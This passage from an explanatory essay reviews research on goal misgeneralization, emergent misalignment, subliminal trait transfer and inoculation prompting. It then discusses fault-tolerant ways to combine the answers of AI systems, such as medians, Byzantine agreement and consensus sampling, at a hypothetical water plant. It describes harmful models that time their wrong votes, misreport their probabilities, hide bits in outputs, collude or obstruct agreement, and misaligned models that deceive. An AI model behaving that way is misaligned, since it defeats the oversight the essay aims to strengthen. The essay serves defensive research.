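In the original experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. So a few examples in which the intended goal and a rival goal require different actions can be enough to fix the problem, provided the developer has thought of the rival. But in a maze game where the reward was usually near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large area before the program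 stopped heading for the corner.

The CoinRun programs learned the same wrong goal whichever random seed the researchers used. Ambiguous training data therefore don't necessarily lead to different goals, and can instead give every program the same unintended one. If the CoinRun programs chose their moves by vote, they would still run past the coin every time.

Even so, two parts of a single program learned different goals from the same rewards. One part chose the moves, and the other estimated how promising each situation was. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times, although the second part rated the spot just before the wall highest.

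### When copies learn different lessons

Copies seem more likely to agree when the training method strongly favours one reading of the data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which some kinds of language model always picked the same grammatical rule out of two possible ones, while others varied from run to run. In the most variable case, copies that all scored above 99% on familiar sentences scored anywhere from near 0% to over 90% on unfamiliar ones. Those experiments used artificial tasks, but the paper also found large differences between copies of BERT, an early language model, trained on natural text. Grammatical rules are not goals, but they pose the same problem for a tester, because testing on familiar sentences could not distinguish the copies.

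A larger experiment, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), compared the prompts on which pairs of models had safety failures. The failures fell on nearly the same prompts when the two models shared a base model (a correlation of 0.984), and on noticeably different ones when their base models came from separate training runs on the same data (0.811). Changing the data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779. A safety test of one system is therefore a less reliable guide than one might expect to a second system trained from scratch in the same way.

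*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the same behaviour is optimal for two goals throughout training, the trained system may pursue the wrong one in new situations. It may be possible to better predict which goal a system will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 different ways, tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and reports a prediction method that fits the results well. Nobody has a comparable method for large language models, so developers have to test each one.

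### Bad answers that spread beyond their subject

Flawed data can change a goal more dramatically than ambiguous data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers never mentioned the security holes. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

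*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that help explain it. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. In the original tests, a model trained on the same insecure code also did not become broadly misaligned when the user had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Because the code was identical, the misalignment seems to have come from what the answers implied about the assistant that gave them.

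Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, using three random seeds. Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions, and none of the correct sets did. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it any, had a similar effect.

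Later studies give some idea of how often models give misaligned answers after such training. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after narrow training on medicine, finance and sport, respectively.

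Owain Evans, who leads the group that discovered the effect, suggested an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Characters who are malicious about Python code but ethical about everything else are rare in the model's training text. Characters who behave badly in general are more common there, and they fit the new data just as well. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside GPT-4o, where they identified a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

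Two studies give reasons to be careful with the numbers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen training sets and found that susceptibility varied widely, with no clear relationship to model size. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in different ways, though deception rose fairly consistently. The study used only one random seed per combination of model and training set, so some of the variation may be chance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow training but found the effect very sensitive to superficial features of the data, including the length of the answers. The controls with correct answers make it hard to dismiss the whole effect as an artefact, but a rate measured on one dataset probably won't carry over to another.

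### The danger in varying data quality

A developer who wants two systems to make different mistakes might train one on worse data. Emergent misalignment matters most for redundancy in this case, and the risk of it appears to depend on whether the model can detect that the data are bad.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on answers ranging from mildly to egregiously wrong and measured how strongly each model still believed, after training, that the answers were wrong. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, which models are more likely to accept, 4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most egregiously wrong dataset. A model that comes to believe a false claim is mistaken, but one that learns to give answers it still represents as false has learned something closer to dishonesty.

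Wang and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, with subtly wrong answers causing slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The two findings can be reconciled, because GPT-4o had written the subtle errors itself, on request, so it could presumably recognise them even if they looked convincing to a person. Wang and colleagues also counted absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and the obviously wrong data produced more absurd answers.

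Correct data do not fully prevent misalignment either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to profess unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Making a system unusual for the sake of variety may therefore be enough to shift its goals.

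For the water plant, leaving storm records out of the training data is probably safer than corrupting them. A second system that has seen few storms will make mistakes in storms because it lacks experience. If the developer instead fills its storm records with doses that the base model can recognize as dangerous, the system may learn that it is the sort of system that gives dangerous doses. The developer can check for this risk before training by asking the base model which of the proposed answers are wrong.

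### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A system can also pick up a goal from another system. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the "teacher", a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a second model, the "student", on them. The student often came to favour the same animal. This effect, called *subliminal learning*, generally did not occur in their experiments when the teacher and student had different base models.

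The proposed explanation relies on two copies of one base model having the same internal settings. The teacher's new preference changes those settings slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student adjusts its settings to reproduce the numbers, they move in the same direction as the teacher's, and the student takes on part of the preference. A model with different internal settings needs a different adjustment to match the same numbers, and that adjustment is usually unrelated to the animal.

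*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines which part of "the same model" matters. The table gives its results for Pythia, a family of small language models. A student counted as affected if it favoured its teacher's animal more than any of the comparison students did, whose teachers had no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Students affected | Typical rise in preference among those affected |
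|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is thus usually weak, though in one run between models that differed in both respects, the preference rose by 61.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found essentially no transfer of three animal preferences between larger models from the OLMo and Qwen families. The largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

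Traits pass between architectures more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that natural language can carry a trait from one architecture to another. This is probably because even carefully filtered text keeps faint traces of the trait that any model can pick up. Over successive generations of models, though, the traits studied mostly weakened or held steady.

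Whether a preference passes from teacher to student also depends heavily on the training method. Tang and colleagues tried a second method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next word. The preference then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless preferences for animals, so it remains uncertain how readily a damaging goal would pass between models.

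Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA adapts a model with little computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original settings unchanged. They found that transfer vanished if the add-on was too small or too large, if they retrained the entire model, or if the test instructions differed from those in training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced part of this to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When they tuned it separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. With the smallest add-on, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they retrained the whole model on the same data.

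The cheapest way to produce several specialised systems is to put a small add-on for each on a shared base. If one of these systems also writes training data for the others, conditions are best for its unintended goals to spread. More data also made transfer stronger.

Using different base models makes it less likely that two systems learned the same false beliefs. It also reduces the chance that one system passes a bad trait to another. This second benefit applies only if the systems learn from each other's output, and it is weakest when one system is trained directly on the other's output probabilities.

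### Attempts to keep the skill and lose the trait

If a useful skill can only be learned from flawed or unusual data, a developer might try to teach the skill without the unwanted trait that comes with it. In *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction to show that trait, and the developer removes the instruction after training. Training is then less likely to change the model's general character, because the instruction already explains the behaviour.

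Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from ordinary training on these answers. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

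The separation was imperfect, because the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals, the wanted habit. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction works better if it brings out the trait before training, so developers can easily compare instructions beforehand. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to bring out the trait, perhaps because the model refuses. It proposes training a small add-on to bring out the trait instead.

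Dubiński and colleagues found the more serious problem that this remedy can hide misalignment without removing it. So can two simpler remedies, diluting the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but not on questions that resembled their training data, such as a question mentioning the sea when the model had been trained on poisonous fish recipes, or a request for an answer formatted as code.

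| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% good recipes, 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 80% good conversations, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 80% good conversations, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
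| User asks for the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on good data worked best here, though it left some misalignment behind. Wang and colleagues had been more optimistic because 120 examples of secure code cut their model's misalignment to 0.1%, but they measured this with ordinary questions. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similarly fast recovery and traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

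Wang and colleagues saw misaligned answers only once the share of bad training data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. But the "toxic" pattern inside the model was already more active at 5%, so watching a model's internal activity might give an earlier warning than questioning it. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in answers formatted as code when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

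The results for inoculation varied greatly with the random seed. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned 90 harmless biographical facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, and then called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those facts. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, and seven of ten copies then called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time without it. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% for some copies and 90% for others.

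Training a model on answers it wrote itself reduced the problem in some cases. Under the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on self-written answers also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen one. Inoculation is worth using when a developer can't avoid flawed data, but a lack of misaligned answers to ordinary questions is poor evidence that it worked.

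### Using disagreement to find the right aim

Training can also make use of ambiguity in the data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several predictors to fit the same data in different ways, then find out which one is right. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One predictor might learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them.

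The method needs labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from the new conditions. Apart from an optional term that stops a predictor from giving the same answer to everything, it minimises

loss = errors on the labelled cases + λ × mutual information on the unlabelled cases

Mutual information measures how much one predictor's answers reveal about another's. Suppose the first predictor answers yes, yes, no, no on four unlabelled cases. If the second answers no, no, yes, yes, they disagree every time, but each one's answers can be worked out from the other's, so the mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit. If the second answers yes, no, yes, no, they disagree only half the time and the mutual information is zero. The loss favours the second arrangement, because a predictor that merely contradicts another is probably using the same clue in reverse.

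A person then labels a few of the cases on which the predictors disagree most, or inspects which parts of an image each one relies on, and keeps the better predictor. When a misleading clue matched the right label perfectly throughout training, this method beat two others that used 128 new labels, even though it used four. On a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy on the hardest group by over 15%.

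Lee and colleagues tested predictors that assign labels, not systems that pursue goals. The follow-up to CoinRun applied a related idea to a goal-directed program. That program kept learning in the new levels without any reward, and in at least one level it turned back for a coin where the ordinary program stayed stuck. At the water plant, the method might produce one system that aims for safe water and another that aims for a clear reading, and an engineer could choose between them with a laboratory test on a day when the meter fails. The method can't help if neither system has the right aim, or if the unlabelled cases don't include a day when the meter fails.

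This use of difference is temporary. The plant discards the system with the wrong aim and still needs a backup that makes its mistakes on different days. But the developer could repeat the procedure for each system in the set so that they all end up with the same aim.

### Whether different goals produce different skills

Page suggests that people may acquire different skills because they have different values (p. 284), which makes the two kinds of diversity harder to separate. People learn the skills that help them get what they want. An engineer who worries about cost learns to notice waste, while one who worries about taste learns about algae. If the same is true of AI systems, giving them all the same goal could make their skills, and therefore their mistakes, more alike.

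The argument depends on people choosing what to learn, but developers mostly choose what AI systems learn. When models do choose, they show little of the variety Page has in mind. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pick their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using one solution or performed poorly, and separate runs of the same model hardly varied. Assigning the models different personas helped only a little.

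Emergent misalignment shows a connection between goals and skills, but not a useful one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, all the models became less coherent after training on bad data, and some became less capable. Their mistakes would differ from the original model's partly because they made more mistakes.

A test of Page's claim would have to separate the effect of goals from the effect of the practice they lead to. Researchers could give copies of one base model different goals and let each copy choose its own training problems. They would give a second group of copies the same goal as one another and exactly the problems that the first group chose. They would then set both groups the same task and compare error correlations within each group at equal accuracy. If the first group's errors overlapped less, different goals would have reduced the overlap more than different practice alone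 did. If the overlap were the same in both groups, a developer could assign varied practice and keep the goals the same.

### Checks after each training change

1. Test accuracy and coherence on ordinary cases. If either has fallen, the system's mistakes may look different only because there are more of them.
2. Supply the correct facts in cases where the intended goal and a plausible rival call for different actions, such as a day when the outlet meter sticks. Include the goals of any other system whose output went into the training data.
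3. Repeat these tests with questions that resemble the training data in subject, format and wording. If the developer used an inoculation instruction, test with that instruction, with similar ones and with its opposite.
4. Run the tests on the exact copy that will go into service, since another random seed can give a different result.
5. Measure error correlation again once the system has passed the other tests.

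## Combining answers when one system may have a harmful goal

A system with a harmful goal could pass all these checks by recognising that they are tests. Whoever combines the systems' answers should therefore allow for the possibility that one of them has such a goal, and choose a rule that limits the damage it can do.

### Why a rule for mistakes can fail for goals

Averaging cancels scattered mistakes, but not the bias from a harmful system that consistently skews its answers in one direction. If two dosing systems correctly report 40 milligrams per litre and a third reports 0, the average falls to about 27. The third system could also raise the average by any amount by reporting a large enough number.

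A majority vote removes that power, but a harmful system can still save its wrong answers for cases where another system errs, as in the earlier example of a pair. Suppose three systems choose between two doses, and two of them are ordinary systems that are each independently wrong 1% of the time. If the third were ordinary too, the vote would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If it is harmful and can always identify the right dose, it can make the vote wrong whenever either of the others is wrong, which is about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99²), or twice the error rate of one ordinary system. The harmful system is right 98% of the time and is never the only one to be wrong, so an engineer reading the records would probably conclude that it has trouble with the same cases as the others.

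For numerical answers, the median is safer than the average. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, notes that if at most t of 2t + 1 values are faulty, the median stays within the range of the good values. If two honest systems report 38 and 42, a harmful third system can't move the median outside that range. The harmful system can still choose where in the range the median falls, so it has more influence when the honest systems disagree more.

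Written answers can't be combined by taking a median, and a single hostile member can do great damage to a group whose members pass text to one another. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a mixture of agents in which six models passed arguments to an aggregator, which then answered questions about a story it had not read. The damage was worst when each of the six models had seen only part of the story. In that case, the group scored 92.8% with no hostile model, compared with 37.9% for the aggregator alone. When one of the six argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, the group's score fell to 44.3%.

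Wolf and colleagues also compared hostile members with mistaken ones. The mistaken members were told that a wrong answer was correct and argued for it in good faith. The hostile members also attacked the right answer and could invent evidence, and they consistently did more damage. The models are old and were following instructions to deceive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The experiment still shows a danger in giving each system different information, because no other member could then correct the hostile one.

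### How many machines it takes to survive one fault

Designers of fault-tolerant computers have calculated how many machines a system needs to survive each kind of fault. The first two rows of the table come from Schneider, and the third comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

| What a faulty machine may do | Machines needed for one fault | Machines needed for t faults |
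|---|---|---|
| Stop, in a way the others can detect | 2 | t + 1 |
| Give a wrong answer to a trusted voter | 3 | 2t + 1 |
| Mislead other machines that must agree among themselves | 4 | 3t + 1 |

If machines fail only by stopping, any answer that arrives is correct, so one spare is enough. If a machine may give a wrong answer, the voter has no way to choose between two that disagree, and a third breaks the tie.

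An example with three machines shows why a fourth is needed. Suppose a sensor station reports to two dosing systems whether the river is muddy or clear, and each system tells the other which report it received. System 1 receives "muddy" from the station, but System 2 reports receiving "clear". Either System 2 is lying or the station sent them different reports, and System 1 can't tell which. If System 2 is lying, System 1 must act on "muddy", because the station is honest. System 1 must therefore also act on "muddy" when the station is lying, since it receives the same messages in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest System 2 that received "clear" must act on "clear", so a lying station can make two honest systems give different doses.

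Adding a third dosing system, for a total of four machines, solves the problem. Each dosing system compares the message it received with what the other two report receiving, and follows the majority. If one dosing system misreports its message, the two accurate reports outvote it. If the station sends false messages, all three dosing systems still report accurately what they received, so they compare the same three reports and make the same choice.

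Unforgeable signatures bring the number back down to three, because they identify any station that signs both "muddy" and "clear". Lamport and colleagues described the problem as a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, and engineers now call a machine *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way.

If one trusted controller collects the doses and runs the pump, the plant needs three dosing systems. Schneider warns that if a single voter fails, nothing else can correct the failure, so the controller should be as simple as possible. A short conventional program is a better choice than another language model.

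These numbers depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting requires all the good machines to produce the same output from the same input. Copies of one program do this, but two well-meaning language models may phrase the same advice differently. The calculation also assumes that no more than t machines fail, but shared errors can make a majority fail together.

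*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models often tolerate more malicious members than the one-third limit allows. On school mathematics problems, groups still reached consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the worst case and machines that can rely only on one another's messages. A model that can solve the problem itself can also use its own answer to judge who is right, but a dosing system that relies on someone else's sensor has no such check.

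### Machines that act in their own interest

It is impractical to count every broken rule as a fault when all the machines could gain by cheating. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, faced this problem when they designed a service in which students or co-workers store backups of one another's files. Each participant benefits from the service but would rather not give up disk space for other people's files. The BAR model takes its name from three kinds of machine:

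- *Byzantine* machines may break the rules for any reason.
- *Altruistic* machines follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- *Rational* machines break the rules only when they gain by it, according to a known measure of costs and benefits.

The service works even if every machine that isn't Byzantine is rational, provided that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n machines are Byzantine. Tolerating one Byzantine machine therefore requires at least five machines in total. The design ensures that rational machines gain nothing by cheating. For example, machines sign their promises, so if one promises to store a file and later returns the wrong data, its signed promise is evidence against it.

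Under this model, a machine counts as Byzantine if it pursues an unknown goal, including one that values harm. The cost-cutting dosing system would count as rational if engineers knew exactly how it weighed money against safety, because they could then set a penalty large enough to make the safe dose its best choice. If it had picked up its goal by accident in training and nobody had measured it, the engineers would have to treat the system as Byzantine. Aiyer and colleagues also count rational machines that collude as Byzantine, so two systems that secretly colluded could exceed a limit of one Byzantine machine.

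### Consensus sampling

A model can hide a message in an ordinary picture, or a security hole in a long program, in ways that provably no inspection of the output can detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares how likely each model was to produce the output, instead of inspecting the output itself.

The designer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each request, the method works as follows:

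1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced exactly that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejected rounds, abstain.

Step 1 produces any given output with a probability equal to the average of all k figures, and the division in step 3 cancels that average. The chance that a round ends with that output is therefore the average of the s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average for the s safe models, however much probability a harmful model gives to a harmful output. Over R rounds, this leads to the guarantee

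probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

A model's risk here is its probability of producing an unsafe output in response to the request. The bound holds for every set of outputs, so it applies however "unsafe" is defined.

Suppose a request has two good answers, A and B, and one unsafe answer, U. Models 1 and 2 are safe, Model 3 is harmful, and the designer sets s to 2 and R to 3.

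| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| Final result | 52.5% | 35% | 0% |

Plain mixing, in which the plant uses a randomly chosen model's answer, would give U 30% of the time. Consensus sampling never gives U, because two of the three models would never produce it. Each round yields an answer with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so all three rounds fail and the method abstains 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If Models 1 and 2 each had a 0.1% chance of producing U, the bound would cap the chance of U at 0.3%.

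Model 3 can still raise the abstention rate, to at most 16.6%, by putting all its probability on U.

A mistake about s is much more dangerous. If Model 2 were an exact copy of Model 3, the method with s still set to 2 would give U 74% of the time, which is worse than the 60% from plain mixing. Setting s to 1 would prevent U, but the method would then abstain 73% of the time. Designers should take the possibility of a shared wrong goal seriously, since the CoinRun programs all learned the same one regardless of random seed.

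### Good answers have to overlap

Now suppose Model 1 always answers A, Model 2 always answers B and Model 3 always answers U. Every answer has a probability of zero under at least two of the models, so the method always abstains, however many rounds it runs. A and B are both good answers, but the probabilities don't distinguish them from U.

Safe systems must therefore overlap in their good answers but differ in their bad ones. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in the first example and none in the second. Kalai and colleagues prove that with three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 keeps the abstention rate after R rounds at or below 0.9 to the power R, a bound that is still 35% after ten rounds.

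A similar limit applies when many machines train one model together, each on its own data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) observes that a strange contribution may come from a malicious machine or from an honest one with unusual data, and proves that some error is unavoidable in this setting, however long training lasts. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) traces this error to the combination of malicious machines and differences in the honest machines' data.

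The need for overlap partly conflicts with the advice to use different base models. Such models probably share fewer mistakes, but they are also less likely to word a good answer identically. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method, and small differences in style can add up over a long text. Different conventions can also prevent overlap. If one safe system writes "40 milligrams per litre" and another writes "20 kilograms per hour", their overlap is zero even though the doses are the same.

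The conflict is much smaller when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that agree also overlap. A dosing system that rounds to the nearest 5 milligrams per litre has only a few plausible answers, so consensus sampling should suit it better than it suits a system that writes reports. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest writing the text with a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, and using larger models to supply short hints or reject bad results.

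Developers can also apply the principle during training. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that datasets collected separately for one task will teach the same skill but have different side effects. They train one "teacher" model on each dataset, combine the teachers' predictions word by word, and train a new model on the resulting text. Their simplest rule for combining predictions takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives to each possible next word, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

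Averaging would be weaker than taking the minimum, because it only dilutes a change that one teacher has learned. If bad data raises a word's probability from 1% to 10% in one of two teachers, the average is 5.5%, while the minimum is still 1% before rescaling. In experiments by Narang and colleagues, the method suppressed both hidden animal preferences and emergent misalignment while keeping the skills that the datasets shared. All the teachers start from one base model, which helps them overlap, but a flaw in that base model would probably survive.

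### Limits of the guarantee

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 requests for pictures, using three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 requests, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, as they acknowledge, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the hostile one was not designed to give ordinary pictures a plausible probability.

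The method can't help if too few of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against *backdoors* (hidden triggers planted in a model during training) than against *jailbreaks* (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many models.

The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time, so it doesn't cover harms that arise only from several answers together. A harmful model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information through each answer, or 2 bits when R is 3, but that could add up to 2,000 bits over a thousand answers.

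A further weakness is that the method assumes it can read each model's true probabilities. Suppose Models 1 and 2 each give U a probability of 0.1%, while Model 3 always produces U but reports a probability of zero for it. Step 3 would then accept U 75% of the time when Model 3 produced it, so about a quarter of all rounds would end in U. The operator therefore has to run the models and read the probabilities directly rather than rely on a supplier's report. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) raises a similar objection to voting rules that give more weight to confident members, because these rules assume that a bad member will report its confidence honestly. In the paper's own method, the agents that receive an answer calculate how much confidence to place in it.

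### The cost of abstaining

Abstention protects the water only if something else can set the dose. A plant that recalculates the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so an abstention rate of 12.5% would mean 36 calls a day to staff who may have lost the skill to answer them. Allowing ten rounds instead of three would cut this to about two calls a week, but it would raise the upper limit on risk from three times the safe models' risk to ten times. This is a good trade if the safe models' risk is one in a million, but a poor one if it is one in a hundred.

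A harmful system that can't corrupt the group's answer may still be able to stop the group from reaching one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had small language models try to agree on a number by exchanging messages. Hostile members rarely led the others to a wrong result, but they often prevented any agreement. Even without hostile members, only 41.6% of the runs ended in a valid agreement. Merely warning the larger of the two models tested that hostile members might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. These failures are another reason to let a conventional program combine the answers. At the water plant, a harmful system could wait to obstruct agreement until a storm, when the staff have the least time to take over.

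Sometimes a group should abstain even though its members agree, because consensus sampling will pass a mistake that the safe models share. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a way to decide when a panel of medical language models should abstain despite agreeing. When shown evidence against their answer, panels that had agreed on a wrong answer changed it 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, while panels that had agreed on a right answer changed it 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. A change of answer is therefore a useful warning, but the panels kept most of their wrong answers. A system with a harmful goal could also refuse to change its answer.

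*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant of consensus sampling that never abstains. If every round fails, the algorithm goes back to the rejected outputs and keeps the s that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the probabilities the systems assigned to that output, leaving out the s lowest, and then picks the output with the largest total.

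In the worked example, this means keeping two of the three rejected outputs and choosing the one with the highest probability under any single model. Model 3 gives U a probability of 0.9, so the variant chooses U whenever it is one of the two. This happens in 65% of the cases where all three rounds fail, so the variant outputs U about 8% of the time overall. The variant's risk bound has an extra term for such cases. The term shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but slowly if the safe models barely overlap.

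The paper's simulations show the same trade-off. With unsafe models in the minority, the original method abstained on 71.8% of requests, answered 20.4% with output from a safe model, and answered 7.8% with output from an unsafe one. The variant answered every request, 82.9% of them from safe models and 17.1% from unsafe ones. Among answered requests, the variant therefore had a larger share of answers from safe models (83%, compared with 72% for the original method), but it delivered more than twice as many outputs from unsafe models.

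*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* defends this choice by arguing that people who need a diagnosis or a working program can't use a refusal. Whether the choice is worthwhile depends on how much harm abstaining does. In the worked example, the variant replaces abstentions on 12.5% of requests with unsafe answers on about 8% and good answers on about 4%. That is an improvement only if an abstention is at least 65% as harmful as an unsafe answer. A plant that can safely hold its last dose for five minutes while someone tests the water should accept the abstentions.

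## How systems with different goals or conventions behave together

Voting, medians and consensus sampling treat the systems as separate sources of answers. Many AI systems now work in teams, where one system acts on messages from another. Differences in goals or conventions can then cause harm before anyone combines the answers, because they affect which messages the systems send and how they interpret them.

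### What changes when payoffs differ

In their 1972 theory of teams, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. No member gains by misleading another, so they only have to work out who should tell whom what, and how to act on what they hear.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a team of language models can fail. The message format can lose information, the sender can leave out relevant evidence, and the recipient can misuse what it receives. A format that carries only probabilities, for example, can lose information about the evidence behind them. If two systems each report a 60% chance of a chemical spill, a third can't tell whether they relied on the same sensor reading or on two separate ones, which would be stronger evidence.

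Members with different payoffs may also withhold or distort information. Suppose one system at the water plant, the watcher, can see whether a spill has reached the river. Another, the controller, can't see the river but decides whether to close the intake.

| River | Intake | Payoff to the controller, and to a watcher with the same goal | Payoff to a watcher that cares only about supply |
|---|---|---|---|
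| Clean | Open | 10 | 10 |
| Clean | Closed | 6 | 0 |
| Spill | Open | 0 | 10 |
| Spill | Closed | 6 | 0 |

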